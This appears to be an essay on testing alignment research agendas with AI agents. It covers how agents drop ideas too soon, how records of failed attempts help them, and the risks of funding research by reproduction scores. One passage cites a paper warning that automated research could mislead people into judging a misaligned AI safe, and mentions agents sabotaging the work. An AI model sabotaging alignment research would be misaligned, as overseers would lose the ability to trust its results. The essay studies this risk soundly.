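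The agents' initial hypotheses were similar to the authors' own, so existing knowledge was enough to suggest where to start. They were much worse at deciding when to persist. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, raising many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

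Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an agent had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had much the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it, though newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't have human newcomers attempt the questions under the same conditions, so it's unclear whether the judgement the agents lacked is also missing from the literature.

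In Anthropic's experiments, people had already made the most important choices by picking the problem and building the measure. Wen and colleagues' agents also made faster progress when each started from a different research direction. Chen and colleagues, however, found no improvement from starting with an experienced researcher's idea. Perhaps Wen and colleagues' agents benefited more from variety than from expert guidance.

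### Records of failed attempts

Knowledge of failed attempts is probably the easiest to write down of the things a successor needs besides the results. Liu and colleagues included records of failed attempts in their research package and tested whether the records helped agents improve on earlier work. They used five machine-learning engineering tasks, none of them about alignment, and each came with a working solution that the agent had to beat.

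Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted each task. One had the solution's code and an account of it written like a research paper. The other had the package, which also described what earlier agents had tried. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the solution, so that neither agent could copy a better answer.

The agent with the record of failures made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it settled in nine minutes on an approach that the other agent took six and a half hours to find. On another, the agent without the record tried a known dead end after 19 minutes and gave up on it. Five and a half hours later, it had forgotten the failure and tried again.

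The agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, it followed the record's suggestions while the other agent found something better. On one of these, which was to speed up a GPU calculation, the agent without the record thought of compressing the input, which the record didn't mention. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent with the record won both. Only a few pairs of runs support this comparison, so luck may explain part of it. But it makes sense that a list of old ideas would help an agent that has few of its own and limit one that could have thought of better ones.

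Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each entry with the type of model that produced it, so that later agents can discount out-of-date conclusions. An alignment agenda would need the same information. An entry recording only that debate didn't help the judge might discourage people from trying it again for years. If the entry also includes the models, the budget and the suspected reason for the failure, a successor with better models can decide whether to try again. Automated research can produce much of this record along the way. In the August experiment, even unsuccessful methods left a short paper, a score and a copy of the code.

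A replication score wouldn't reflect any of this, because an agent can reproduce a published result without knowing what failed before it. Asking agents about the failures is a better test. When Liu and colleagues asked about dead ends and rejected alternatives, agents with the package scored 81.4 per cent and agents with the ordinary write-up and code scored 15.7 per cent.

### Deciding what to document and what to fund

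The case for testing agendas with agents is strongest when the aim is to improve the documents, which doesn't require ranking the agendas. When an agent guesses a setting wrongly, its mistake may point to a missing sentence that the authors could add in a few minutes, if they are still available.

Using the scores to decide which research to fund is much riskier. Success rates will tend to be highest for agendas with small models, short experiments and numerical results. Funding based on the scores would therefore favour training known faults out of small models over agent foundations, or over supervising systems whose work nobody can check. It would also give researchers a reason to choose questions with easily reproduced answers, and alignment research could become more codified because they neglected its hardest problems.

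Reproducing an alignment result is also different from knowing what it means. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests and model organisms, and judge how relevant the results are to the system they care about. An agent may reproduce such a result perfectly even if that judgement is wrong. The paper warns that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

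A funder could reasonably prefer the better documented of two similar interpretability projects, on the grounds that results nobody else can reproduce are of little use and that a young field should reward work others can build on. But this argument gives little support for preferring interpretability to agent foundations, because the difference in their scores may come from the kind of question they ask.

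A high score for an agenda might even be a reason to spend less on human researchers in that agenda. Wen and colleagues argue that working on well-specified problems takes people's time away from the vaguer problems that most need human judgement. If agents can both reproduce and extend an agenda's results, a funder could leave more of that work to agents and pay people to work on questions that nobody can score yet.

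If an agenda scores low, a funder should find out why before deciding anything. The authors could answer the agent's questions and correct its plan before it tries again. If it then succeeds, the funder should pay the authors to write down what they told it. If it still fails, the obstacle may be the agent, the computing budget or a skill that's hard to put into words. Better documents might then make little difference, and the money may do more good paying for a few newcomers to work alongside the authors for a year.
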